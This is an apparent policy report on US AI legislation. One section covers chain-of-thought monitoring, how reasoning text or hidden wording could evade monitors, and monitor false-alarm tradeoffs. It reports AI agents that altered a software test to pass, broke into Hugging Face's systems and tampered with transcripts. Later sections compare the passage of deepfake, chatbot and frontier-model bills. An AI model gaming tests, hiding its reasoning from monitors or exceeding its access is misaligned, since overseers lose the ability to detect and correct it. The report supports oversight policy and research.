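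The administration also can't give companies the broad protection from state laws that they want from Congress. A large developer that keeps every promise in the accord will still need an audit under Illinois law in 2028. Companies therefore have a reason to bargain over a federal statute, and the Democrats who take control of Congress in January could offer some preemption of state laws in return for stronger duties.

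## Could a law require models whose reasoning can be inspected?

One of the stronger duties Congress could impose is a requirement that people be able to inspect how a frontier model reasons. No US legislature has done this. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers, to catch misbehavior. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported that catching misbehavior this way was getting harder, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

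### How a model writes out its reasoning

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, it passes all the text so far through a fixed series of calculations, called layers. It then adds the token to the text and starts again. The number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence before it writes the next token. If a problem needs more steps, the model can write an intermediate result, read it on the next pass and continue from there, much as a person does long division on paper.

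Developers strengthen this behavior through reinforcement learning, training that rewards the model for reaching a good answer. The resulting models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Users generally see only the answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning.

The full chain of thought can reveal a model's intentions because the model usually has to write out a complicated plan there to work through it. Suppose an engineer asks the model that can hack a power company to look for flaws in one test machine. The model finds none, but works out that a password left in a file would give it access to the live control network. Its first few commands might look like ordinary testing, but its chain of thought would probably mention the password and the network. A monitor, usually a second AI model, could read this and alert a person before any damage was done.

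Researchers have seen milder versions of this. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes a model that wrote that it intended to "fudge" a software test, then altered the test instead of fixing the code.

Someone still has to read the model's reasoning. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that this system was not running at the time. A law that only required readable reasoning would not have helped.

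### Why the text can mislead

A chain of thought is something the model writes, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this can happen:

- The model settles on an answer early and then writes a plausible justification for it.
- The model needs the extra passes that writing gives it, but the words have little to do with the work it does in them.
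- The wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see.

No single test detects all three. Some training choices also make the text less informative. A model may be able to complete an easy task without writing anything, so the method works best on hard tasks.

Interpretability research could in principle avoid these problems, because it studies a model's internal calculations instead of the model's own account of them. But the tools are immature. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". When the nonprofit research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91-page report.

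A law requiring developers to explain a model's internal calculations before release would be premature, because no developer could do this for a frontier model. A regulator would have to either block every release or accept explanations it could not check. A more modest rule could give outside researchers access to a model's internals. OpenAI is also studying activation monitoring, which looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity without fully explaining it.

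Some experimental models use latent reasoning, which carries intermediate results forward as internal numbers instead of words and leaves a monitor nothing to read. No developer has confirmed using a design like this in a frontier model. Press reports suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" design, which runs the text through the same layers more than once before writing, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed it. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by an IAPS researcher, describes designs without readable text as the most concerning way to lose this form of oversight, because models' internals are still very hard to interpret.

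### What the measurements show

The best-known statement on the subject is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from the leading developers, the UK government and universities. It called the ability to read a model's reasoning a valuable but fragile opportunity, acknowledged that some misbehavior would go undetected, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect that ability. The breadth of the author list shows how widely researchers share this view, but the paper made an argument and did not report an experiment.

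In experiments with hints, models often didn't disclose what had influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. If a model switched to that answer, it had evidently used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%.

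*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reported better results from a larger test, which gave misleading hints to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. In 10,506 cases a model followed the hint to a wrong answer, and it mentioned the hint in its reasoning or its answer in all but 11.8% of them. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases.

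These studies used different models and grading methods, so the gap between their results does not show that models became more honest. Grading alone can change the result. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated grader judged that models had acknowledged their hints 69.7% of the time, while another judged that they had done so 82.6% of the time. If a law had set a minimum of 75%, the models would have failed under the first grader and passed under the second.

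Hint tests also use questions that a model can often answer without much reasoning. In a comment on *A concrete roadmap towards safety cases*, its author argued that monitoring can be useful despite a low score, as long as the model has to reason readably before it can cause a catastrophe. A high score can be falsely reassuring, because the usual measures can't detect reasoning hidden in the wording. For a law about catastrophic risk, the important question is therefore how much a model can do without writing its plan down.

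The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it down has grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra on mathematics problems that the model had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra could solve about half of the problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes. For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that the new figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

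Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules while reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was around 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the rule 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model with this much control might also be able to leave out what a monitor looks for, though that doesn't mean it would choose to.

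OpenAI summarized its results as a substantial decrease in monitorability. Astra often wrote less than Sol, and sometimes nothing, so a monitor had less evidence. Most of the difference between the models disappeared when they wrote at similar length, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on tasks that required a chain of thought. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions still caught almost everything in several tests, but not all.

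The evidence from other developers is more mixed. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than earlier ones but still legible, and found no increase in the model's control over its reasoning after accounting for length. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) suggests that developers can reverse some of the decline, since training models for monitorability improved it in several settings. It is not yet known whether the gains would last through further training.

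Reading a model's reasoning is still useful, especially on long and difficult tasks, but a law that relied on it could become outdated within a few model generations. OpenAI expects that more declines like Astra's would soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehavior.

### What existing laws and bills require

No enacted US law requires developers to keep a model's reasoning readable, and none of the federal bills described so far appears to. The three state laws require developers to report some cases of deception by a model, but a developer that can't read the model's reasoning is less likely to notice the deception and report it.

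A developer could make its own commitments binding under these laws. OpenAI has said that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that its models behave well, but it did not state the limit in the system card. If it put a specific limit in the safety framework that California requires, it would have to comply with it, at least until it revised the framework.

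A bipartisan federal bill introduced in March 2026, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), would make developers of certain large models disclose how they train, evaluate and monitor them, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. A developer could comply by disclosing that its monitoring worked badly. The SAFE AI Act would leave officials to decide whether its safety standards covered readable reasoning.

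The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure. Signatories agree to give some outside evaluators access to chains of thought "if available", so a developer whose model had no readable reasoning would not break the commitment.

Older laws on explaining automated decisions are meant to help people contest a decision or correct an error in their file. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a rejected applicant specific reasons, and EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. A lender can comply by saying that the applicant's income was too low, without anyone reading a model's chain of thought. Such an explanation would not help catch a model planning to enter a power company's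 network, because the people at risk have not applied for anything and don't know that a decision is being made.

The lack of a bill requiring readable reasoning is probably due more to timing than to opposition. Korbak and colleagues published their paper in July 2025, after SB 53 had already passed the California Senate, and OpenAI reported the sharp decline with Astra only in September 2026. Some politicians have since taken notice. Senator Chris Van Hollen, for example, pressed Sam Altman about the model. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argued in *Suspicious Minds* (Lawfare, 2026) that more capable AI must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan have raised regulation as one possible way to preserve transparent designs.

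### Four possible clauses

A legislator who wanted to act on these concerns could write at least four different clauses. A duty to publish a measurement would resemble the disclosure duties that states have already enacted. Limits on training or design would be the kind of development mandate that legislators have usually removed from bills.

| Clause | Can officials measure compliance? | Cost to developers | Can officials enforce it? | Advantage to foreign rivals |
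|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a monitorability measure | Partly, because companies use different tests | Low | Yes, but checking accuracy requires access | Small |
| Keep and share reasoning records | Yes | Moderate, mostly for storage, privacy and security | Yes, through audits | Small |
| Restrict training that degrades readability | Poorly | Uncertain | Only with inspectors inside companies | Moderate |
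| Ban unreadable designs | Partly, because nobody has agreed on a cutoff | Possibly very high | Yes, with access to the design | Large |

Publishing a measure would be the easiest requirement to adopt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, already recommends that developers run standard tests, once they exist, and report the results. Davies and Bearman compared 21 possible indicators and chose five:

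- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design
- how easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how well it matches the model's actual reasoning, using several tests
- what share of harmful behavior escapes the monitor
- how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions

Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fully reported the last indicator and only partly reported the other four. The companies also used different tests, so nobody could reliably compare their models. Davies and Bearman chose not to prescribe a test, partly because developers might train their models to score well on it. Leaving the test open makes sense for disclosure, but a law that set a minimum score would need a fixed test.

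A law requiring only disclosure would also have limited force, because it would leave the decision to release a model entirely to the company. OpenAI published Astra's decline, attracted heavy criticism and released the model anyway. It had a reason to release it, since Astra respected security restrictions more often than Sol did in other tests.

A duty to keep reasoning records would be more useful after something went wrong. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what evidence to keep. A statute could require developers to keep full records of their most capable agents' reasoning and actions for, say, a year, and to give investigators access. It should also require developers to store the records where the agents can't reach them, because METR found that agents in the Hugging Face case had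 altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

Developers have good reasons not to publish records of their models' reasoning. Competitors could train their own models on them, and the records sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They would also include customers' private data. Sharing the records only with qualified evaluators would address much of this, and some companies have already given METR access on agreed terms. Without a legal duty to share the records, access is uneven. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on one measure because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

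An auditor can fairly easily check whether records exist and are complete. The record-keeping duty would not cover someone who downloads a model and runs it privately, since the developer never sees the resulting text. But it would apply to the internal testing and large commercial services where the most capable models from US companies run, and it would give foreign competitors little advantage.

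Restricting how models are trained is harder. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", but only when all else is equal. To enforce that advice as law, officials would have to inspect training methods, which companies guard closely and outsiders can rarely verify. Evaluators working inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, might be able to check them.

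Even a well-enforced restriction on direct training pressure could fail to stop a model from gaining control over its chain of thought. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet the model's control over the text increased during reinforcement learning. A broad restriction could also prohibit helpful work, such as the training that improved monitorability in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Congress could ban a bad result instead of a training method, but the law would again depend on an agreed way to measure that result.

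A ban on unreadable designs would most directly address the danger that models stop reasoning in readable text, but legislators would have to define "unreadable", since every model does some reasoning between tokens. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends a measure from Google DeepMind called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers has a depth of about 100. A looped design that used the same layers ten times before writing a token would have a depth of about 1,000. Third parties might be able to verify a developer's figure through staff interviews and a whistleblowing channel, without seeing the design.

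Legislators could cap the depth, but nobody knows what depth makes a model dangerous. Redwood Research proposes only that companies report it, including for internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Covering prototypes matters because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built a product around it.

The cost of a ban would depend on what Delaney and colleagues call the monitorability tax, the amount a developer gives up by keeping its models monitorable. If an unreadable design could do the same work with 20% less computing power, a company that spent $5 billion a year running its models would be paying $1 billion of that to keep them readable. Each company might be willing to pay if its competitors did too, and a national law could assure US companies of that. It could not bind a Chinese developer that served customers elsewhere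 or published its weights, so Delaney and colleagues also consider international agreements.

A conditional rule would probably be better than an outright ban on moving away from chains of thought. Shah and Dragan suggest that developers should have to show that any such move does not make a model harder to monitor. This rule would allow activation monitoring or another method to replace reading the chain of thought. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly enough for this purpose, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

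For now, a duty to keep records and give evaluators access to them looks like the best of the four options. It doesn't depend on an agreed score, and regulators would need the same records to check any measure they adopted later.

### What a legislator would have to specify

A clause requiring developers to monitor their models effectively would be short, but most of the difficulty lies in defining "effectively". Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks in a month, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

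The monitor catches 90 harmful tasks and misses 10. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, fewer than one in a hundred. If a person needed five minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take about 840 hours, a month's work for roughly five full-time employees. OpenAI could afford that, but reviewers who dismiss more than 99 of every 100 flags may start to dismiss the correct ones too.

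A law that required only a 90% detection rate would let a company comply by flagging everything, so the law would also need to limit false alarms. If the company cut its false-alarm rate to 0.01%, it would have about 190 flags, and nearly half would be real attacks. But a monitor that flags less usually misses more, so the legislature would have to decide how many missed attacks to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

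The share of correct flags also depends on how common harmful tasks are. With the original monitor, if 10,000 of the million tasks were harmful, 9,000 of 18,900 flags would be correct. A company could therefore make its monitor look far better by testing it on a set with many harmful tasks. In real use, nobody would know about the 10 harmful tasks the monitor missed, so regulators would have to rely on tests that include known harmful tasks. The law would have to specify who designs those tests and whether the model is told to avoid detection.

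They would also need to know how much of the monitor's success came from reading the reasoning. Suppose a monitor that saw only actions caught 70 of the 100 harmful tasks, and one that also read the reasoning caught 90. If the next model wrote out less of its reasoning and the second monitor caught only 72, reading the chain of thought would add almost nothing, even though the model still produced one. If both monitors caught 95, reading it would add nothing, but the public would be safer. The safer model would still fail under a rule based only on the difference between the two figures.

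The law would also have to define how soon someone must read a flag for it to count as a catch. If an agent can break into a power company in a day, counting a flag that someone reads a week later would raise the measured catch rate without preventing the break-in. For the most dangerous actions, the law could require the system to pause until a person has checked the flag. But applying that rule to every flag would delay almost 10,000 harmless tasks a month.

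Congress could write into the statute the parts that will change slowly, such as which harms count, what records developers must keep and how quickly a person must respond. It could leave detection rates and test methods to an agency that can update them. But that would bring back the pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic opposed in SB 1047.

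## Why have laws against particular AI harms passed more easily?

Under a law against publishing sexual deepfakes, a prosecutor has to show that the defendant published the image, that it depicts a real person, and that the person did not consent. None of this requires detection rates or test sets. States have passed dozens of these laws since 2023, and more recently a smaller number on chatbots that endanger children. But most bills on these subjects still fail, and bills that would put open-ended duties on companies have done little better than development mandates.

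### How often each kind of bill passes

Most AI bills fail, whatever their subject. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, from the legislative tracking firm MultiState, reports that states considered 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, or 12%. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that 175 of 1,116 bills became law from 2020 to 2025, or 16%. Legislators seldom vote down the bills that fail. *AI Watermarking* (2026) examined 43 measures on labeling and disclosing AI content and found that most of the unsuccessful ones expired when the legislative session ended.

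Congress passes an even smaller share of AI bills. A student-led study of 150 federal AI bills, presented by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, found that three had passed, none of them on AI safety, and 89 had stalled in committee. Three is too few to show what makes a federal bill pass, and some of the study's figures are inconsistent. It reports that 4.23% of the bills either passed or lost a vote, but it counts only four such bills out of 150, which is 2.7%. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of current bills, listed only one enacted law in August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual images.

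State figures are better for comparing types of bill. The first four rows below come from another MultiState update, *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), which covers most of that year. The last row comes from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

| Type of state bill | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
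| Deepfakes, 2025 | 301 | 68 | 23% |
| Government use of AI, 2025 | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| Health care, 2025 | 83 | 9 | 11% |
| All AI bills except deepfakes, 2025 | 779 | At most 50 | 6% or less |
| Companion chatbots, first half of 2026 | Over 100 | 14 | Under 14% |

Deepfake bills passed at more than three times the rate of other AI bills. But bills on how government agencies use AI passed at almost as high a rate, although few of them involve an identifiable victim. Like most deepfake bills, they cost AI companies little.

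Other trackers give different figures for deepfakes. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law* reports that about 8% of deepfake bills became law, but it identifies only about two dozen deepfake laws since 2019. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 64 in just over half of 2025, including 42 on sexual deepfakes, so CAID's tracker probably misses most deepfake laws.

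*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence against the idea that laws against particular harms pass easily. It sorts 386 state bills from 2025 into three groups. Bills to protect individuals passed least often, while 38.6% of those on responsible governance passed. The group protecting individuals mixed sexual deepfakes with much harder subjects, such as AI in health insurance decisions. An earlier count by the same team found no enacted laws on sexual deepfakes, so that count seems to have been either very early or incomplete. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that every bill with a sympathetic victim will pass easily.

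Frontier bills did surprisingly well by the same measure, passing at a higher rate than deepfake bills, though there were very few of them. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 state bills that could affect private companies, excluding changes to criminal law. About 3% of the bills, six or seven, concerned frontier or foundation models. Two of those, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, passed both chambers. Both lost their strictest provisions before they became law.

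AI bills that regulate companies seem less likely to pass than other AI bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 1,033 AI bills in 2025, and about 30% would have placed obligations on industry, according to a breakdown by Gluck and colleagues. MultiState counted 144 AI laws that year, of which 28, or 19%, contained mandates for the private sector. The two trackers use different definitions, so the comparison is only rough.

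### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed

Before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Congress had failed to pass similar bills, including the SHIELD Act in 2023 and the DEFIANCE Act in 2024, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). Two Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and Representative Maria Elvira Salazar of Florida, sponsored the new bill. One of its best-known advocates was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager who was 14 when a classmate used AI to make fake nude images of her and spread them on Snapchat. Melania Trump also campaigned for the bill. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

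The law's criminal ban covers real intimate images as well as deepfakes. The law also requires online platforms to remove, within 48 hours of a victim's notice, an image published without consent. Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) shows that the criminal ban took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to set up a removal process. Platforms that take down images in good faith get legal protection for doing so.

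Neither part applies to a company merely for building the model that produced the image. Large platforms already had systems for removing content, and several, including Meta and Snap, endorsed the bill.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups objected to the removal rule. They argued that a 48-hour deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful images without checking the complaint, and that the law did too little to deter false complaints. These serious objections concerned free expression, and few members of Congress wanted to vote against Berry's bill on those grounds.

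A sympathetic cause and nearly unanimous support were not enough to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate passed a new version by unanimous consent in January 2026, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, but Steptoe's August tracker listed no House vote. Bills against particular AI harms also have to compete for floor time.

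### Deepfake laws in the states

State legislators had an easier time drafting laws than Congress because most states already banned distributing private sexual images without consent. Legislators could add a few words to cover images made with AI. Virginia did this first, in 2019, according to *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*. The number of states with laws on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 in the first half of 2025, by Ballotpedia's count.

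Bills against sexual deepfakes usually have support from both parties, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*, and most of the victims are women and children. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) observe in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* that conservative states favor penalties for specific harms, while Democratic-leaning states are more willing to regulate how companies manage risk. Both parties can accept a penalty for publishing sexual deepfakes, but a duty to assess risks appeals mainly to Democrats.

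*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Family Studies, reviewed 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Eighty-two of them, in 38 states, were about deepfakes. Only 33 of the 276 contained rules specifically for AI developers or the businesses that use their systems.

Some states have begun to hold more companies responsible. California's AB 621 extends liability to businesses that keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site after someone notifies them, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine, which represents start-ups, expects later bills to cover payment processors, cloud providers and the makers of AI tools. Such bills could create the industry opposition that earlier deepfake bills mostly avoided.

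### Chatbot laws and the children's bills in Congress

Companion chatbots simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user. Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers made these chatbots a political issue. The family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, sued Character.AI after he became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself in 2024. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI after his suicide in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from them.

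No state enacted a chatbot law in 2024, by Gluck and colleagues' count, but several did in 2025. California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal users and refer those users to crisis services. They must also remind minors at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue.

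Most of these duties are cheap to meet and easy to check. A company can program the reminder once, and an inspector can test it by using the chatbot for three hours. The protocol requires more judgment, but the law does not make the company prove that its chatbot is safe before children use it.

Similar laws spread quickly in 2026. Brennen counted 14 by July 1, six in states where Democrats controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers, and eight in states where Republicans did. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want strong parental supervision and age checks.

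Tennessee went much further with SB 1493, which, as Engine describes it, makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation in certain ways. Victims can seek $150,000 in damages, and a court can order a company to shut down or retrain the model. Engine opposes the law and may describe it in the most alarming terms. Still, the law shows that a legislature will sometimes regulate training itself, even with criminal penalties, when the worry is familiar.

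In Congress, a mild bill has advanced further than a strict one. The House passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety measures, on June 29, 2026. Its chatbot provisions come from the SAFE BOTs Act, which would require chatbot providers to tell minors they are talking to an AI system and not a licensed professional.

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. Josh Hawley leads the bill in the Senate. Reason listed 12 cosponsors from both parties and thought the bill had a strong chance of becoming law, but by August Steptoe still listed it only as introduced. The bill's age checks would affect every adult who uses a chatbot, because a company can't identify minors without checking everyone. Opponents warn that this could link people's private conversations to their government ID.

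### How harm laws differ from development mandates

| Feature | Sexual-deepfake laws | Companion-chatbot laws | Development mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | The person in the image | Mainly children and teenagers | Usually nobody yet |
| Harm already seen | Yes | Yes, according to several lawsuits | Break-ins by AI agents, but no catastrophe |
| Existing legal category | Privacy, harassment and child abuse law | Consumer protection and negligence | Some overlap with negligence and product safety |
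| Remedy | Punish the publisher and remove the image | Warnings, crisis referrals and lawsuits | Tests, audits, security rules or release bans |
| Who pays | Offenders, and platforms for removals | Chatbot companies | The largest AI developers |
| Support in both parties | Usually | Yes, with disputes over age checks | Some, but Democrats lead most bills |
| Industry resistance | Low | Moderate, and higher for bans and age checks | High |

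Sexual-deepfake laws have the advantage on every factor in the table, so their success doesn't show which factor matters. Comparing two bills that are alike in most respects is more useful, because the remaining differences are more likely to explain why only one passed.

### Same victims, different outcomes

The closest comparison comes from California, where Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots, on October 13, 2025. The same legislature had passed both bills in response to the same deaths. AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations with them.

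Newsom thought such broad restrictions might effectively ban children from using these products. He had a point, since no developer can rule out every harmful conversation. But the veto also shows that a bill making safety a condition of release can fail even when the victims are young. He had already vetoed a similar condition in SB 1047.

After AB 1064 failed, its supporters turned to a ballot initiative, while legislators wrote new bills. By August 2026, two bills with age checks and audits, AB 2023 and SB 1119, had each passed one chamber, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

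Two of Senator Dick Durbin's bills allow a similar comparison in Congress. His DEFIANCE Act would make people liable for the sexual deepfakes they create, and no senator objected to it. His AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for harm their systems cause, and when Reason wrote about it, Hawley was its only cosponsor. The second bill also covers many more kinds of harm, so the bills differ in more than who is liable. Still, the comparison suggests that senators find it much easier to hold individual wrongdoers liable than to hold AI companies liable.

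### When victims and a familiar law were not enough

Colorado's 2024 AI Act had several features that supposedly help a bill. It dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. The victims were identifiable, at least in principle, and discrimination was already illegal. The act required both developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent this discrimination. They also had to assess and manage the risks.

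The technology industry persuaded legislators to narrow the bill before it passed, according to CAID. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to rework it. They postponed its start date from February to June 2026. Opponents then challenged it in federal court, the Justice Department joined the case, and a court order paused enforcement. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, which relies mainly on notice and disclosure. Engine notes that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments.

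In the same year that Colorado passed its original AI Act, it enacted a law on deepfakes in political ads and another on deepfakes used for stalking and harassment, both with broad support. The deepfake laws are much easier to comply with. A person can comply by not publishing harmful images, but the AI Act required an employer that used an AI hiring tool to manage its risks even if the tool worked perfectly. The act also covered many businesses, most of which had never built an AI system, so the technology industry had plenty of allies in opposing it.

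Bills that spread costs over many businesses can create opposition. Frontier bills cover only a few very large developers, but this doesn't eliminate opposition, and SB 1047 still failed to become law.

Support from victims' families and both parties was not enough to get the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill on social media rather than AI, through Congress. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online lobbied for it, and the Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024. The bill would have required platforms to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent harms such as eating disorders. House Republican leaders worried that this duty could lead to censorship, and the House did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended.

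Several of these failures involved a "reasonable care" standard, which appeared in SB 1047, Colorado's original act, the Kids Online Safety Act, and a Virginia bill on high-risk AI that the governor vetoed in 2025. Supporters like the standard because it adapts as technology changes and doesn't tell companies how to build their products. Companies dislike it partly because they can't be sure they have complied until a court or regulator decides. They can plan for a specific requirement, such as a three-hour reminder or a 48-hour removal deadline, even if they find it annoying.

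Illinois's audit requirement fits this pattern. An audit costs more than a chatbot reminder, but a developer can plan for it too. Even for frontier models, a definite duty seems easier to pass than a general one. This can't be the whole explanation, since California legislators dropped a similar audit. But drafters can make a duty more definite, while they can't supply an identifiable victim for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

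### Election deepfakes and the role of past harm

Laws on election deepfakes show that legislators will act before much harm has occurred. Sixteen states approved such laws ahead of the 2024 election, according to R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025). The institute, which favors limited government, found little evidence that AI affected the campaign as much as people had feared. States kept passing these laws anyway, and Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* counted 28 states with them by January 2026.

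Public Citizen found that these bills had bipartisan support in every state that passed one. One reason may be that legislators are also candidates, so they can easily imagine a fake video of themselves appearing shortly before an election. Such videos harm Republicans and Democrats alike. The remedies were also familiar. In 2019, Texas made it a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in prison, to publish certain deceptive videos within 30 days of an election, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026). Other states required a disclosure, as states often do for political ads.

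Supporters of development mandates could take some encouragement from the 16 states that legislated against a danger that was still mostly hypothetical. Their laws show that the lack of past victims can't be an absolute barrier to frontier laws. But an election deepfake is much easier to picture than a model that evades its developer's control, and banning election deepfakes costs AI developers almost nothing.

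These laws have been easier to pass than to defend in court. The US Constitution gives political speech especially strong protection, so a state that restricts it must show that the restriction serves a compelling purpose and limits as little speech as necessary. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two 2024 California laws on deceptive election deepfakes. He found that the first, which restricted distributing them, violated the right to free speech. He found that the second, which required large platforms to block or label them, conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

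Courts can strike down a law against a particular AI harm even if the law is popular. Laws requiring safer development also face some constitutional objections, but requiring developers to secure a model's weights restricts speech much less directly than banning AI-generated political videos.

### Which differences seem to matter most

The best single predictor in these cases is whether a bill would make AI companies meet an open-ended standard of safety. Bills that would have done so mostly failed, whether they concerned teenagers or catastrophic risk. An identifiable victim helps a bill get attention, but it did not save AB 1064 or Colorado's original act. An existing legal category makes drafting easier, but it did not save Colorado's act either. Past harm isn't necessary, since the election laws passed without it.

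Bipartisan support also seems important, at least in the states. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (Khan, Akengin and colleagues) analyzed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026. It found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while bipartisan support was decisive in whether a bill became law. The method can't prove that bipartisan support causes bills to pass, because an uncontroversial bill will attract both parties and pass anyway.

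Tennessee's felony law is an exception because it passed despite burdening developers heavily. The state has few large AI developers to oppose a bill, and the law targets something many parents already fear. Denford and colleagues speculate that powerful technology companies slow AI bills in rich, Democratic-leaning states. If they are right, strict laws face the best-organized opposition in the states with the most interest in frontier models.

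These cases are few and differ in more than one respect, so the ranking is tentative. It does suggest that much of the apparent advantage of harm laws over development mandates comes from bills that punish individuals or give companies small, definite tasks. A harm law that required chatbots to be safe before release would face many of the same objections as SB 1047.

### What harm laws cannot reach

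If thieves steal the weights of a model that can hack a power company, existing law can punish them only if the police find them. Even then, no court order can reliably recover every copy.

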